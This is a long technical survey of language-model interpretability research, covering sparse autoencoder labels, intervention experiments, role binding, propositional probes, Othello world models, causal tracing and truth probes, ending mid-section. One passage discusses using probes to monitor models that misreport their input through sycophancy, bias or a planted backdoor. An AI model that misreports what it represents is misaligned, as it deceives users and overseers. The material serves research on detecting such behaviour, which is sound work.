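Paulo and colleagues score a label by the effect of an edit. They have the model continue prompts with and without the edit, then measure how much the text produced with the edit raises the probability that a second language model assigns to the label. The edits being compared must be equally strong, because an edit that makes the model repeat one word endlessly is very easy to label. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, which fits the earlier finding that some latents are easier to describe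 by what they promote.

Huang and colleagues' neuron labels did badly here too. In one type of test, the model reads "The year after 2023 is" with some of its neurons set to the values they had when it read "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. Swapping neurons chosen by their labels worked about as well as swapping random ones on most tasks, except when the labels were about numbers. Neurons chosen because their activity tracked the concept did much better, so the network held usable information, but the labels were a poor guide to which neurons held it.

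### Dallas, Texas and California

The best-known successful intervention comes from 2025 work by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which Šekrst and Geld (2026) take as their standard for interpretability in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. The Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it could have learned to associate Dallas and "capital" directly with Austin.

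A graph of which features contributed to which showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the model answered, which suggested that the model reached its answer in two steps. To test this, the researchers replaced the "Texas" feature with a "California" feature, and the model answered "Sacramento".

After the edit, the model named the capital of the state that the researchers had inserted, which is much more informative than a wrong answer would have been. An edit that merely disrupted the model would not be expected to produce that capital. If the model had relied only on a direct link from Dallas to Austin, changing the state should have left the answer unchanged. Something after the edited point must therefore take a state and return its capital. The experiment does not rule out an additional direct link that the edit overpowered.

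These features belong to a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute that researchers trained to imitate the model in a more readable form. Šekrst and Geld point out that the graph describes the substitute, and is evidence about the original only as far as the two work alike. But the original model produced the answer "Sacramento", and the substitute's features would probably not have had the predicted effect if it had got the computation badly wrong. This reduces the worry without removing it. The method also takes so much human effort per prompt that nobody could apply it to everything a model does.

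### When an edit misleads

An intervention can have exactly the predicted effect and still give the wrong idea of how the network works. Makelov and colleagues made this argument in 2024, and Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate it with three numbers. For input A the activation is (2, 0, 1), for input B it is (0, 0, 0), and the output is the sum of the second and third numbers:

| | Activation | Output |
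|---|---|---|
| Input A | (2, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Input B | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Input B after the edit | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |

The first number differs between the two inputs, but no later part of the network uses it. The second can change the output, but it is zero for both inputs. Only the third differs between the inputs in a way the network uses.

Suppose a researcher believes that the direction (1, 1, 0) represents the difference between A and B. Along this direction, A measures √2 and B measures 0. Copying A's value into B gives (1, 1, 0), and the output changes from 0 to 1, the same output as for A. The edit takes information from a number that the network ignores and writes it to one that is normally idle. The third number, which determines the output in the unedited network, does not change.

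Copying the numbers one at a time exposes the mistake. Copying only the first gives (2, 0, 0) and an output of 0. Copying only the second changes nothing, because it is zero for both inputs. Copying only the third gives (0, 0, 1) and an output of 1. This check is much harder in a real network, because nobody knows in advance which components are idle.

Redundancy causes the opposite mistake. Suppose two latents both carry the information that a subject is plural, and the network picks a plural verb if either is active. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher might conclude that the network uses neither. Removing both shows that the network relied on them. Huang and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 XL. They found no task on which changing a single neuron had the predicted effect, but changing all the MLP neurons together did. The information may have been duplicated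 or spread thinly over many neurons, and changing one neuron at a time can't show which.

### Matching claims to evidence

Take a latent labelled "negative sentiment". Someone might claim that the label is right, that the latent predicts whether a review is negative, or that the model uses it to judge reviews. Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that claims like these need different evidence, which for this latent would be roughly as follows:

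| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The label fits | Correct predictions on new text, including near misses and text that activates similar latents | The passages from which the labeller wrote it |
| The latent predicts negative reviews | Accuracy on unseen reviews, compared with a probe on the original activations | A correlation in the data used to choose the latent |
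| The model uses the latent to judge reviews | Edits that keep the error, with controls and tests of other routes | A change in the output after one edit |

The comparison with a probe matters because SAEs can look better than they are. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work by Kantamneni and colleagues in which classifiers built on latents lost much of their apparent advantage once ordinary probes could also combine information from all the tokens in a text. A latent can be useful for steering even if the explanation of how it works is wrong. The edit in the three-number example would reliably change the output, which is enough for someone who only wants control.

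Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work by Marks and colleagues on grammatical agreement, which traced circuits of latents, kept the reconstruction errors as separate parts of the circuit, and tested the effects by intervention. They accept this as evidence of a mechanism in the sentences tested, and want to see it repeated on other tasks and kinds of text. The same project produced the labels that McCann counted, 101 of which were "plural nouns". Its interventions could distinguish the latents that shared this label by their effects.

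## From separate concepts to a proposition

Even if the label of every latent active on a sentence has passed all of these tests, the labels don't amount to a proposition. "The nurse warned the pilot" and "The pilot warned the nurse" both contain the concepts *nurse*, *warn* and *pilot*, so the list of active concepts is the same for both and doesn't show who warned whom.

If a network only adds concept vectors together, the sum doesn't show which concept has which role. With nurse = (1, 0) and pilot = (0, 1), the sum is (1, 1) whether the nurse warned the pilot or the pilot warned the nurse. To represent who warned whom, a network has to bind each concept to its role, and a translator has to find out how the network does this.

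### Multiplying concepts by roles

In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed a solution that uses multiplication. Each concept, or filler, has a vector, and so does each role, such as agent (the one who acts) or patient (the one acted on). The tensor product of the two vectors, written with the symbol ⊗, binds the filler to the role. It is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the filler's ith number times the role's jth number. Adding the matrices for all the filler-role pairs in a sentence gives a single matrix for the sentence.

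Let agent = (1, 0) and patient = (0, 1), and leave out the verb, which is the same in both sentences:

| | "The nurse warned the pilot" | "The pilot warned the nurse" |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | nurse ⊗ agent + pilot ⊗ patient | pilot ⊗ agent + nurse ⊗ patient |
| First row of the matrix | 1 0 | 0 1 |
| Second row of the matrix | 0 1 | 1 0 |
| Matrix times agent | (1, 0), the nurse | (0, 1), the pilot |
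| Matrix times patient | (0, 1), the pilot | (1, 0), the nurse |

The two sentences now have different matrices. Multiplying either matrix by the agent vector, a step called unbinding, recovers who gave the warning.

Unbinding with the role's own vector works here because the two role vectors are at right angles. If patient were (0.6, 0.8), multiplying the first matrix by agent would give the nurse plus 0.6 of the pilot. The vector (1, −0.75) would still recover the nurse exactly, because its product with agent is 1 and its product with patient is 0. Such a vector exists for every role as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. As with features, the direction used to write a role can differ from the one used to read it.

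### A test on 29,645 sentences

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) tests whether the activations of real networks have this form. The test sentences all follow the template "the [subject] will [verb] the [object]". The subject and object come from a list of 77 occupations, such as nurse and pilot, and the verb is see, help, visit, teach or call. The combinations make 77 × 5 × 77 = 29,645 sentences.

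An activation is a vector and not a matrix, so the researchers wrote out the matrix as one long list (the operation "vec" below) and used a learned linear map to turn it into an activation:

ĥ = W vec(subject ⊗ r₁ + verb ⊗ r₂ + object ⊗ r₃) + b

They left the network unchanged and trained the word vectors, the role vectors r, the map W and the bias b to minimise the squared error on 80 per cent of the sentences. This approximation takes only the three words and their roles as input.

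They applied it to three language models and three embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. For the language models, they used the last-layer activation at the full stop. They also trained TopK SAEs on the same activations and built other SAEs directly from the tensor product vectors, with one latent for each word in each role. In the table, fit is the FVE on unseen sentences. Latent quality is how often a latent is more active on a sentence with its word in its role than on one without it, so chance is 50 per cent.

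| Model | Type | Fit of the tensor product | Latent quality, trained SAE | Latent quality, built SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Embedding | 0.94 | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | Embedding | 0.92 | 92.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Embedding | 0.90 | 80.8% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Language | 0.71 | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| OLMo2-13B | Language | 0.64 | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Language | 0.74 | 97.9% | 99.9% |

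The tensor product describes the embedding models well and the language models less well. Zhang and McCoy suggest that this is because the language models were not trained to summarise a sentence at its full stop. But these sentences differ in only three words, so the unexplained 26 to 36 per cent of the variance must come from the way particular words combine, or from limits of the approximation.

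The built SAEs have 77 + 77 + 5 = 159 latents, whereas a dictionary with one latent per sentence would need 29,645. The gap grows quickly with vocabulary. For 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs, there would be 2,100 role-specific latents but 100 million sentence latents, about three times as many as in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. The 159 latents reconstructed the activations well, with an FVE of 0.92 to 0.99. For every model except ModernBERT, they fit better than the tensor product itself, probably because an SAE receives the activation and can adjust the strength of each latent.

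For the built SAEs, however, the researchers supplied the right concepts in advance. The high scores show that role-specific latents can describe these activations, but not that an SAE would find those latents unaided. The trained SAEs did find many of them, but the researchers had searched over training settings and used data in which only three things vary, far fewer than in ordinary text.

A network could also pass these tests if its directions for "nurse as subject" and "nurse as object" were unrelated. In a tensor product, however, both directions contain the same vector for "nurse". To test this, Zhang and McCoy trained new approximations for the embedding models on sentences in which seven of the nouns were never subjects and seven others were never objects. The average FVE was 0.95 on sentences with the noun-role combinations left out of training, compared with 0.97 on other unseen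 sentences. The approximations could hardly have predicted these activations so well if the two directions for each noun were unrelated.

They also checked whether the language models use this structure. A model given "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the" should continue with "linguist". Copying activations from this prompt into one about an actor can change the answer if the layer and token position are right. The researchers got almost exactly the same effects using a difference computed from the tensor product vectors (the correlation was at least 0.999 in all three models). This is good evidence that the approximation captures what changes when the subject changes, but a separate direction for each subject would be enough to produce the same result.

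In the template, the subject is also always the first noun and the agent, so the "roles" could be positions in the sentence, grammatical functions or parts in the event. Passive sentences such as "The pilot was warned by the nurse" would separate these, but the dataset has none.

### Two clauses at once

A list of role-specific latents is enough to translate a single clause, but it can be ambiguous when there are two. "Nurse as agent", "warn" and "pilot as patient" fit "The nurse warned the pilot" but not "The pilot warned the nurse". If an activation represents "The nurse warned the pilot and the chef called the judge", the active latents are two agents, two verbs and two patients, and the list doesn't show which belong together. Four readings fit, including one in which the nurse called the judge and the chef warned the pilot.

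The simple tensor product has the same problem, since multiplying by the agent vector gives the sum of the vectors for the nurse and the chef. One remedy is to give each clause its own roles, such as "agent of the first clause", which would double the dictionary to 318 latents. Another is to bind whole clauses to roles in a larger structure. Zhang and McCoy used neither and left varying structures to future work. A third remedy is to give everything in the first clause one tag and everything in the second another, and language models seem to do something like this.

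### Binding vectors

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave language models short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. To answer "Bangkok" for Bob, the model has to connect Bob with Thailand. It can't have learned this connection in training, so the information must be in its activations.

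Their explanation is that the model adds a tag, or binding vector, to each activation:

| Token | Activation |
|---|---|
| Alice | Alice + e₀ |
| France | France + a₀ |
| Bob | Bob + e₁ |
| Thailand | Thailand + a₁ |

When asked about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches Bob's. Smolensky needed multiplication, but addition is enough here because each name and each country has its own token position and doesn't have to share its activation with another word.

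If this is right, swapping the tags should swap the answers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference a₁ − a₀ by averaging over many texts, so that the particular countries cancelled out. They then added this difference to the activation for the first country and subtracted it from that for the second, and did the same for the names. These are the results for a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, as the share of answers that matched the original text:

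| Change | Asked about the first person | Asked about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries' tags swapped | 0% | 3% |
| Names' tags swapped | 0% | 1% |
| Both swapped | 97% | 99% |
| Random vectors used for both | 97% | 100% |

The fourth row is the most convincing, because a second swap restored the original answers. If a swap simply damaged the activations, a second one would have damaged them further.

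The tags don't depend on where the words are. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the model's position information so that the two names gradually traded places, the answers hardly changed. Tags from one task also worked in others, and mixtures of tags worked as tags, while random vectors did not. They found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families, though one question-answering task used a different one.

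### Reading out propositions

Once researchers can read the tags, they can assemble propositions from separate words. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) aim to turn the activations for "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist" into WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). Chalmers describes another case, in which one probe finds names, a second finds countries, and a third checks which name and country have matching values in the part of activation space that holds the tags. If Greg's values match Italy's, the output is LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

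An ordinary probe is trained for a single proposition, so covering 100 names and 50 countries would take 5,000 probes. The compositional method needs only three. Chalmers finds the method suggestive but still highly regimented and far from open-ended. Matching tags show that Greg and Italy belong together, but not how they are related. None of the steps he describes reads the relation itself, so "lives in" must come from the design of the probe. The method could therefore misread a text about Greg leaving Italy as saying that he lives there.

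The practical purpose of decoding propositions is to monitor the model. A model can misreport the text it was given, for example because of bias, sycophancy or a backdoor (a hidden trigger planted in training). Feng and colleagues hypothesise that the model still represents the text accurately inside. If they are right, comparing the decoded propositions with the model's answer would expose the misreport.

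### Which entity and which relation

Two studies from 2026 looked for how models represent the relation between paired items, as well as the pairing itself. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used longer texts in which each entity has several relations. For example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. They numbered the entities and the relations in order of appearance, so Berlin is at entity 2, relation 2. In Llama 3 8B, a linear method recovered both numbers almost perfectly from just a few dimensions of the answer words' activations. When plotted in two dimensions, the activations formed a rough grid with one cell for each pair of numbers.

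The researchers then moved the activation for "Berlin" around the grid. The model's score for "Berlin" as the answer about Jose's home was highest when the activation was in its own cell, and fell as the activation moved away. Large changes within the grid's dimensions greatly reduced accuracy, while changes in random dimensions had little or no effect. Shifting the relation number by one step made the model favour the answer from the neighbouring cell.

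Each fact has its own cell, which addresses the problem of two clauses. But a cell's coordinates are only numbers, so to turn "entity 2, relation 2" into a sentence, a translator still has to find out from other activations that entity 2 is Jose and relation 2 is living somewhere. Dai and colleagues also mention 2025 work by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, which found that models mix several binding mechanisms, so a method that reads only one may miss some bindings.

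Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, looked for relations in the differences between activations. Their probe maps each entity's activation to a point in a smaller space. The distance between two points should show how closely the entities are related, and the direction from one to the other should show the type of relation. Reversing the relation should reverse the direction, so the direction from nurse to pilot in "The nurse warns the pilot" should be the opposite of that in "The pilot warns the nurse."

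The experiments covered five kinds of structure, including family trees, spatial layouts and people who follow or help one another. The texts contain both "The pilot follows the teacher" and "The farmer is helped by the teacher", in random order, so word order doesn't show who the agent is. In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, the rank correlation with the true structure was about 0.8 for whether a relation exists and 0.5 to 0.7 for its type, compared with close to zero in a randomly initialised copy. Adding the probe's directions to the activations also shifted the model's answers, so the model uses them to some extent.

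These correlations are too low for a reliable translation, and they fell as the number of entities grew. For the type of relation between agents and patients, adding two entities reduced the score by more than half.

The geometry also has limits. A step along "mother" followed by a step along "father" ends at the same point as the same steps in reverse, yet a mother's father and a father's mother are different people. Diego-Simón and colleagues therefore expect the code to hold only locally in family trees. Mutual relations are also a problem. The probe's target for "warns" is 1 if the nurse warned the pilot and −1 if the pilot warned the nurse. If each warned the other, the target is 0, the same as if neither had, and only the distance between the points shows that the two people are related.

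### Facts that change

The facts stay fixed in all these texts. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies texts in which the facts change. Each text describes the contents of seven boxes, then gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends with "Box 1 contains the". A model could update a record of all the boxes as it reads, or it could collect the relevant information only when it reaches the unfinished sentence at the end.

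The researchers trained linear probes on CodeLlama-13B's activation at the final "the". Probes that predicted which box each object was in scored below 0.3 on objects mentioned in the text, where guessing gives about 0.12. Probes that predicted whether an object was in the box in question scored nearly 0.9, where guessing gives 0.5. The model therefore seems to assemble the contents of one box when it reaches the question, without keeping a full record in one place. Linear probes can miss information stored in another form, but the researchers also found no running record in the activations for the instructions.

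The older probe in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) was designed to read a beaker's final contents from the words that first described it. This is possible in BART and T5, the models it used, because their encoders let each token attend to the whole text. In a model that reads from left to right, later instructions can't alter earlier activations. The activations for "the jar is in Box 2" don't change when the jar is later moved, so a propositional probe that read only the opening description would report an outdated fact. A translator has to combine activations from several token positions, and those at the end of the text may depend on the question.

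### Negation

Removing an object from a box is close to negating a proposition, because it makes "the object is in the box" false. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama handles removal by attaching a "removed" tag to the object, which makes the object a less likely answer for every box, including boxes that the instruction didn't mention.

This predicts specific mistakes. If the hat is in Box 3 and the text says "Remove the hat from Box 0", the hat should still be in Box 3. CodeLlama-13B left it out in 84 per cent of such cases, and Llama 3.1 70B in 49 per cent. When two boxes each held a pill and the text removed one, CodeLlama wrongly dropped the other in 56 per cent of cases and Llama in 27 per cent. Erasing the tag in a single layer corrected 59 to 74 per cent of these errors. Llama was almost always right when an object was removed and then put back, so the mechanism is cruder in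 some models than in others.

Tang and colleagues' probes for the tag distinguished whether an object was never in a box, is in it, or has been removed from it. The probes could read the removal of the jar from Box 2 both at the word "jar" and at the box number, but only erasing this information at the object's word brought the object back into the answer. The model thus encoded that the jar was no longer in Box 2, but its answer relied on something closer to "the jar is gone", so a translation based only on the box-number probe would give the wrong proposition.

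Negation in ordinary language is harder still. "The nurse did not decide to warn the pilot" and "The nurse decided not to warn the pilot" contain the same concepts, and the nurse and the pilot have the same roles in both. To tell them apart, a translator has to find out whether *not* applies to the deciding or to the warning. To represent this difference, a tensor product would have to bind *not* to one part of a nested structure.

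The studies of binding hardly test negation. Zhang and McCoy's template has no negative sentences, and Diego-Simón and colleagues' descriptions never state that a relation is absent. The output of propositional probes is also ambiguous. If LivesIn(Greg, Italy) is missing, the text may have denied it or may never have mentioned where Greg lives.

### What a dictionary keeps of this structure

Chalmers concludes that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts than propositions. He accepts that some latents may represent whole propositions, and mentions one in Claude 3 Sonnet for the fact that some code is unsafe. But he rules out a separate latent for every proposition, and the numbers of nouns and verbs above support this. Role-specific latents would not need to be so numerous, so a dictionary might still be useful for propositions if its latents combined in an orderly way.

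Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether a phrase activates the latents of all its parts, which would be the simplest orderly way to combine concepts. They added adjectives to nouns. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents active on "shovel" in "This is a shovel" should stay active in "This is a yellow shovel". Typically, 20 to 60 per cent of them switched off, and adding more adjectives switched off more of them.

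SAEs can avoid this fault, since sufficiently wide ones combined latents in the expected way on artificial activations made from known features. Absorption does not seem to be the main cause, because Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to reduce it, showed similar losses. Bolik and colleagues also argue that interference between directions does not adequately explain the losses. In the middle layers of a small Gemma 3 model, about 60 per cent of the lost latents had been active in an earlier layer, so the network may already have used some of that information.

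The count does not measure how much of the shovel's meaning disappears. It treats weak and strong latents alike, and the lost latents had slightly less reliable labels than those that stayed. Some of the lost latents may concern which word is likely to come next, which an adjective can change. Still, someone who compares lists of latents to see what two sentences have in common will find many differences unrelated to the sentences' meaning.

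Another kind of order is additive effects. If removing one latent lowers a score by 1 and removing another lowers it by 2, removing both should lower it by 3. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested this in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, using six tasks in each of three models. They removed hundreds of different combinations of the 16 strongest latents on each prompt and measured how well the sum of the individual effects predicted the result.

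The effects mostly added up. In all 18 cases, the sum of the effects left less of the variation unexplained for latents than for other directions spanning the same space. For grammatical agreement in Mistral-7B, about 2 per cent was unexplained with latents and 12 per cent with the other directions. This counts in favour of SAEs, because the latents are better units for predicting effects than arbitrary directions.

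Allowing for interactions between pairs of latents improved the predictions in every case. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual effects rose from 0.978 to 0.996. When the researchers steered models on a set of difficult exam questions, single effects alone predicted the results much less well, and adding interactions raised the correlation from 0.587 to 0.779. But these interactions don't show who did what to whom, because a term for the joint effect of "nurse" and "pilot" would be the same whichever of them gave the warning.

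### Dictionaries with interaction terms

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, put interactions into the dictionary itself. An ordinary SAE that represents "Starbucks" with latents for "star" and "coffee" can't distinguish the company from a text that happens to mention both. PolySAE keeps the usual encoder but adds products of latent strengths to the decoder:

ĥ = b + Dz + λ₂B(z ⊗ z) + λ₃Γ(z ⊗ z ⊗ z)

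Here z is the list of latent strengths and D is the ordinary dictionary. B assigns a direction to each pair of latents and Γ assigns one to each triple, while λ₂ and λ₃ set how much the pairs and triples contribute. When "star" and "coffee" are both active, the decoder can add a direction that belongs to neither. Storing a separate direction for every pair would take far too many parameters, so the pairs share a small number of directions. With this sharing, the SAE for GPT-2 small is only about 3 per cent larger.

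The researchers compared PolySAEs with ordinary SAEs on four models of up to about 2 billion parameters. PolySAEs had similar reconstruction error but scored about 8 points higher on average when a single latent was used to identify a text's topic, language or sentiment. The gains were 11 to 12 points on GPT-2 small and 1 to 5 on Gemma-2-2B. The strength of an interaction was almost unrelated to how often the two latents occurred together (a correlation of 0.06), so the added terms do more than record which words often appear together. A language model rated 12 per cent of 70,000 interacting pairs as highly interpretable combinations of their two parts.

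In a steering test, adding PolySAE's directions for "Canada" and "oil" to GPT-2 made it name the Keystone XL pipeline, while adding an ordinary SAE's directions made it name the Trans Mountain pipeline. PolySAE made the intended word more likely than the ordinary SAE did in 21 of 27 such combinations. But the steering added only the two latents' individual directions, so it shows that training with interaction terms improved those directions and doesn't test the interaction terms themselves.

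PolySAE addresses combinations that mean something new, which is a different problem from recording who fills which role. The product of the strengths for "nurse" and "pilot" is the same in either order. Role-specific latents would solve this for one clause but not for two. When the nurse warns the pilot and the chef calls the judge, all four latents are active, so the product for the nurse and the judge is as large as the product for the nurse and the pilot. More generally, if two texts produce the same latent strengths, any decoder will return the same activation for both, however many products it includes, so any difference between them must already be in the code.

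Chalmers suggests using an SAE to supply the concepts and binding probes to determine which of them belong together. An SAE's open-ended list of concepts would make up for the fixed vocabulary of propositional probes. The binding probes would still have to handle unstable sets of latents, several binding mechanisms, and facts that a model assembles only when a question requires them.

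## From a proposition to a belief or a goal

Suppose the binding probes work and return the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. The network could be treating this as a fact, supposing it for the sake of argument, quoting someone who said it, or attributing it to a character who is mistaken. It could also be steering the story towards an outcome in which Greg lives there. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to know what causes the network to represent the proposition and what the network does with it.

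### Information and use

Chalmers finds two principles behind many philosophical theories of what a mental state represents. On an information principle, a state represents rain if it correlates with rain under the relevant conditions, such as those in which the system learned. Probes test for this kind of correlation. On a use principle, a state represents rain if it leads to processing and behaviour directed at rain, which interventions test for.

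Carrying information is too weak a criterion for belief because it is so common. Smoke carries information about fire, and even an untrained network carries information about its input. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) ran linear probes on an Othello network with random weights. The probes correctly classified about 73 per cent of squares as black, white or empty, compared with 53 per cent for always guessing "empty".

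Under the philosopher Fred Dretske's stricter definition, a state carries the information that *p* only if *p* is certain given that state. This causes a different problem, because a state that carries information can then never be wrong. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain his solution, which is that a state represents the information it carried at the end of learning. It can then be wrong if it later occurs when *p* is false.

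Knowing only how a model uses a feature leaves too many interpretations open. An edit that makes a model answer "Rome" may have changed what it represents about a building, or may only have made the word "Rome" more likely. Behaviour also depends on beliefs and goals together. Someone carrying an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want shade. Chalmers notes that accounts based on information work fairly well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition, where accounts based on use work better, and that theories increasingly combine the two.

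The philosopher Jacqueline Harding adds a third requirement, that the state be able to misrepresent. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this as a test, arguing that misrepresentation alone doesn't explain anything. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes the resulting claims less general.

### Editing an Othello board

In Othello, a player places a disc and turns over the opponent's discs that lie in a line between it and another of the player's own. Li and colleagues trained their network on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares, without giving it the rules or a board. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorising the games can't explain this, because the rate was still only 0.02 per cent when they removed from the training data every game that began with one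 particular opening move, out of four possible.

Their best probe, a small neural network, misread only 1.7 per cent of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then found the linear "mine" and "yours" directions described earlier and used them to edit the board. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they changed the activation x at every layer to

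x′ = x + αd

where d is the "mine" direction for that square and α sets the size of the change. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal ones it missed. The average was 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it. When they erased a disc instead, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

This is strong evidence that the network has information about the board and uses it. The probes recover the board state, and the edits change the moves as the rules of Othello require. Li and colleagues' edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network wasn't just recalling similar games. It uses the board state much as a player uses a belief about where the discs are. The experiment provides no evidence of a goal such as winning, since the training games had no strategy to learn.

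Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 onwards, the correct moves could often be read from an earlier layer of OthelloGPT than the complete board could. Edits to the model's internal board still worked in these late positions, with 0.11 errors on average, so the model probably uses a shortcut as well as the board. The two-step summary in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), in which the model updates the board and then works out the legal moves, therefore oversimplifies the second half of the game.

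### Facts in a text world

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* applied a similar approach to text games. Given the sentence "The only thing in the chest is an old key", it is true that the chest contains the key, false that it contains an apple, and unknown whether someone has eaten the apple. The probe combined the model's activations at each mention of an object with an encoding of the proposition, and classified the proposition as true, false or unknown. It could therefore distinguish a proposition that the text ruled out from one it left open, which a plain list of decoded propositions can't do.

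With the language model T5, the probe got every proposition right for 96.9 per cent of objects and pairs of objects. Always guessing the most common answer scored 81.8 per cent, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Complete descriptions of a situation are a harder test. The probe got 53.8 per cent of these entirely right, compared with 1.8 per cent for guessing and 11.3 per cent for a network with random weights.

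The researchers' only test of whether a model uses such activations was in a different setting, with beakers of coloured liquid. They took two texts that began with the same beaker contents. In the first text, the first beaker is then drained, and in the second text, the second beaker is. They copied the activations describing the second beaker from the second text into the first text. If the model uses these activations, it should now behave as though both beakers were empty. T5's next instruction was consistent with both beakers being empty 75 per cent of the time, compared with 38 and 29 per cent for the unedited texts.

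The study shows that the model encodes information about the key and the chest, but not that the model uses it. It shows both for the beakers, though imperfectly. Neither result is about belief in the ordinary sense. A reader can keep track of where the dragon is in a novel without believing in dragons, and a model that tracks the key may only be representing what is true in the game.

### The Eiffel Tower in Rome

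Causal tracing starts from how a model uses information. Chalmers describes its best-known application, in which Meng and colleagues (2022) looked inside the language model GPT-J for the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They recorded the model's activations as it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They then corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer gave that answer, and restored the original activations one place at a time to see which brought "Paris" back. The last layer before the output had the largest effect, as expected, but certain activations in a middle layer also had a large effect.

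Researchers can then retrain that layer so that the model answers "Rome". The change also affects responses to prompts they didn't train on. For example, the edited model advises people who want to see the Eiffel Tower to fly to Rome. Because the edit changes weights, it targets a dispositional belief, which the model holds even when it is processing something else.

However, the edited model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "The Eiffel Tower". The test is slightly unfair because Rome has other towers, but someone who believed the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would probably think of it. Chalmers also reports that such methods handle "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately, which suggests they find something closer to an association between words than a proposition. Causal tracing shows that a middle layer helps to produce a family of answers about the tower, but not that the layer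 stores a belief the model can use whether the prompt starts with the tower or with Rome.

### Looking for a mark of truth

All three methods require a researcher to choose the propositions in advance. A more ambitious approach is to look for a general marker that the network attaches to whatever it represents as true. A single probe for that marker could then show whether the network represents any given sentence as true.

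Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on activations from true and false statements and got high accuracy. Their statements included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly" but no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would give. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) reports that this happened even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

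An invented example shows how a good probe can fail like this. Suppose the first number in an activation records whether the underlying claim is right, ignoring any "not", and the second records whether the whole sentence is true:

| Sentence | Activation | Probe along (1, 1) | Probe along (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Penguins can fly | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
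| Paris is not the capital of France | (1, −1) | 0 | −1 |
| Penguins cannot fly | (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

Both probes classify the first two sentences correctly, so training data without negations gives no reason to prefer the right one. The probe along (1, 1) cannot tell the other two sentences apart.

Burns and colleagues (2022) avoided labels altogether and relied on consistency. If a statement is probably true, its negation is probably false. Their probe gives a statement the probability p and its negation the probability q, and training minimises

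(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term, the square of the smaller probability, stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. The total is 0.25 when p and q are both 0.5, but only 0.01 when p is 0.9 and q is 0.1.

Truth isn't the only property that behaves this way. If most Westerners believe a statement, they reject its negation, so a probe for what most Westerners believe could also get a perfect score of zero, as could a probe for what is true in some fictional world. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method, too, was unreliable when they rephrased sentences with negations.

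Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for truth directions that would survive such changes. One of their probes uses the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. They found that the direction can differ even between closely related groups of statements, such as plain and negated statements about cities. One of their hypotheses was that models represent the truth of various kinds of statement without a single feature for truth.

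### Do truth probes generalize?

Later studies support that hypothesis. *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) improved error detection by reading activations at the exact tokens of an answer, but its probes generalized only between tasks that required similar skills.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, measured the directions themselves. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one, and they averaged these differences to get a direction. To answer a new question, they chose the option whose activation lay furthest along this direction. They compared this method with choosing the option the model gave the highest probability.

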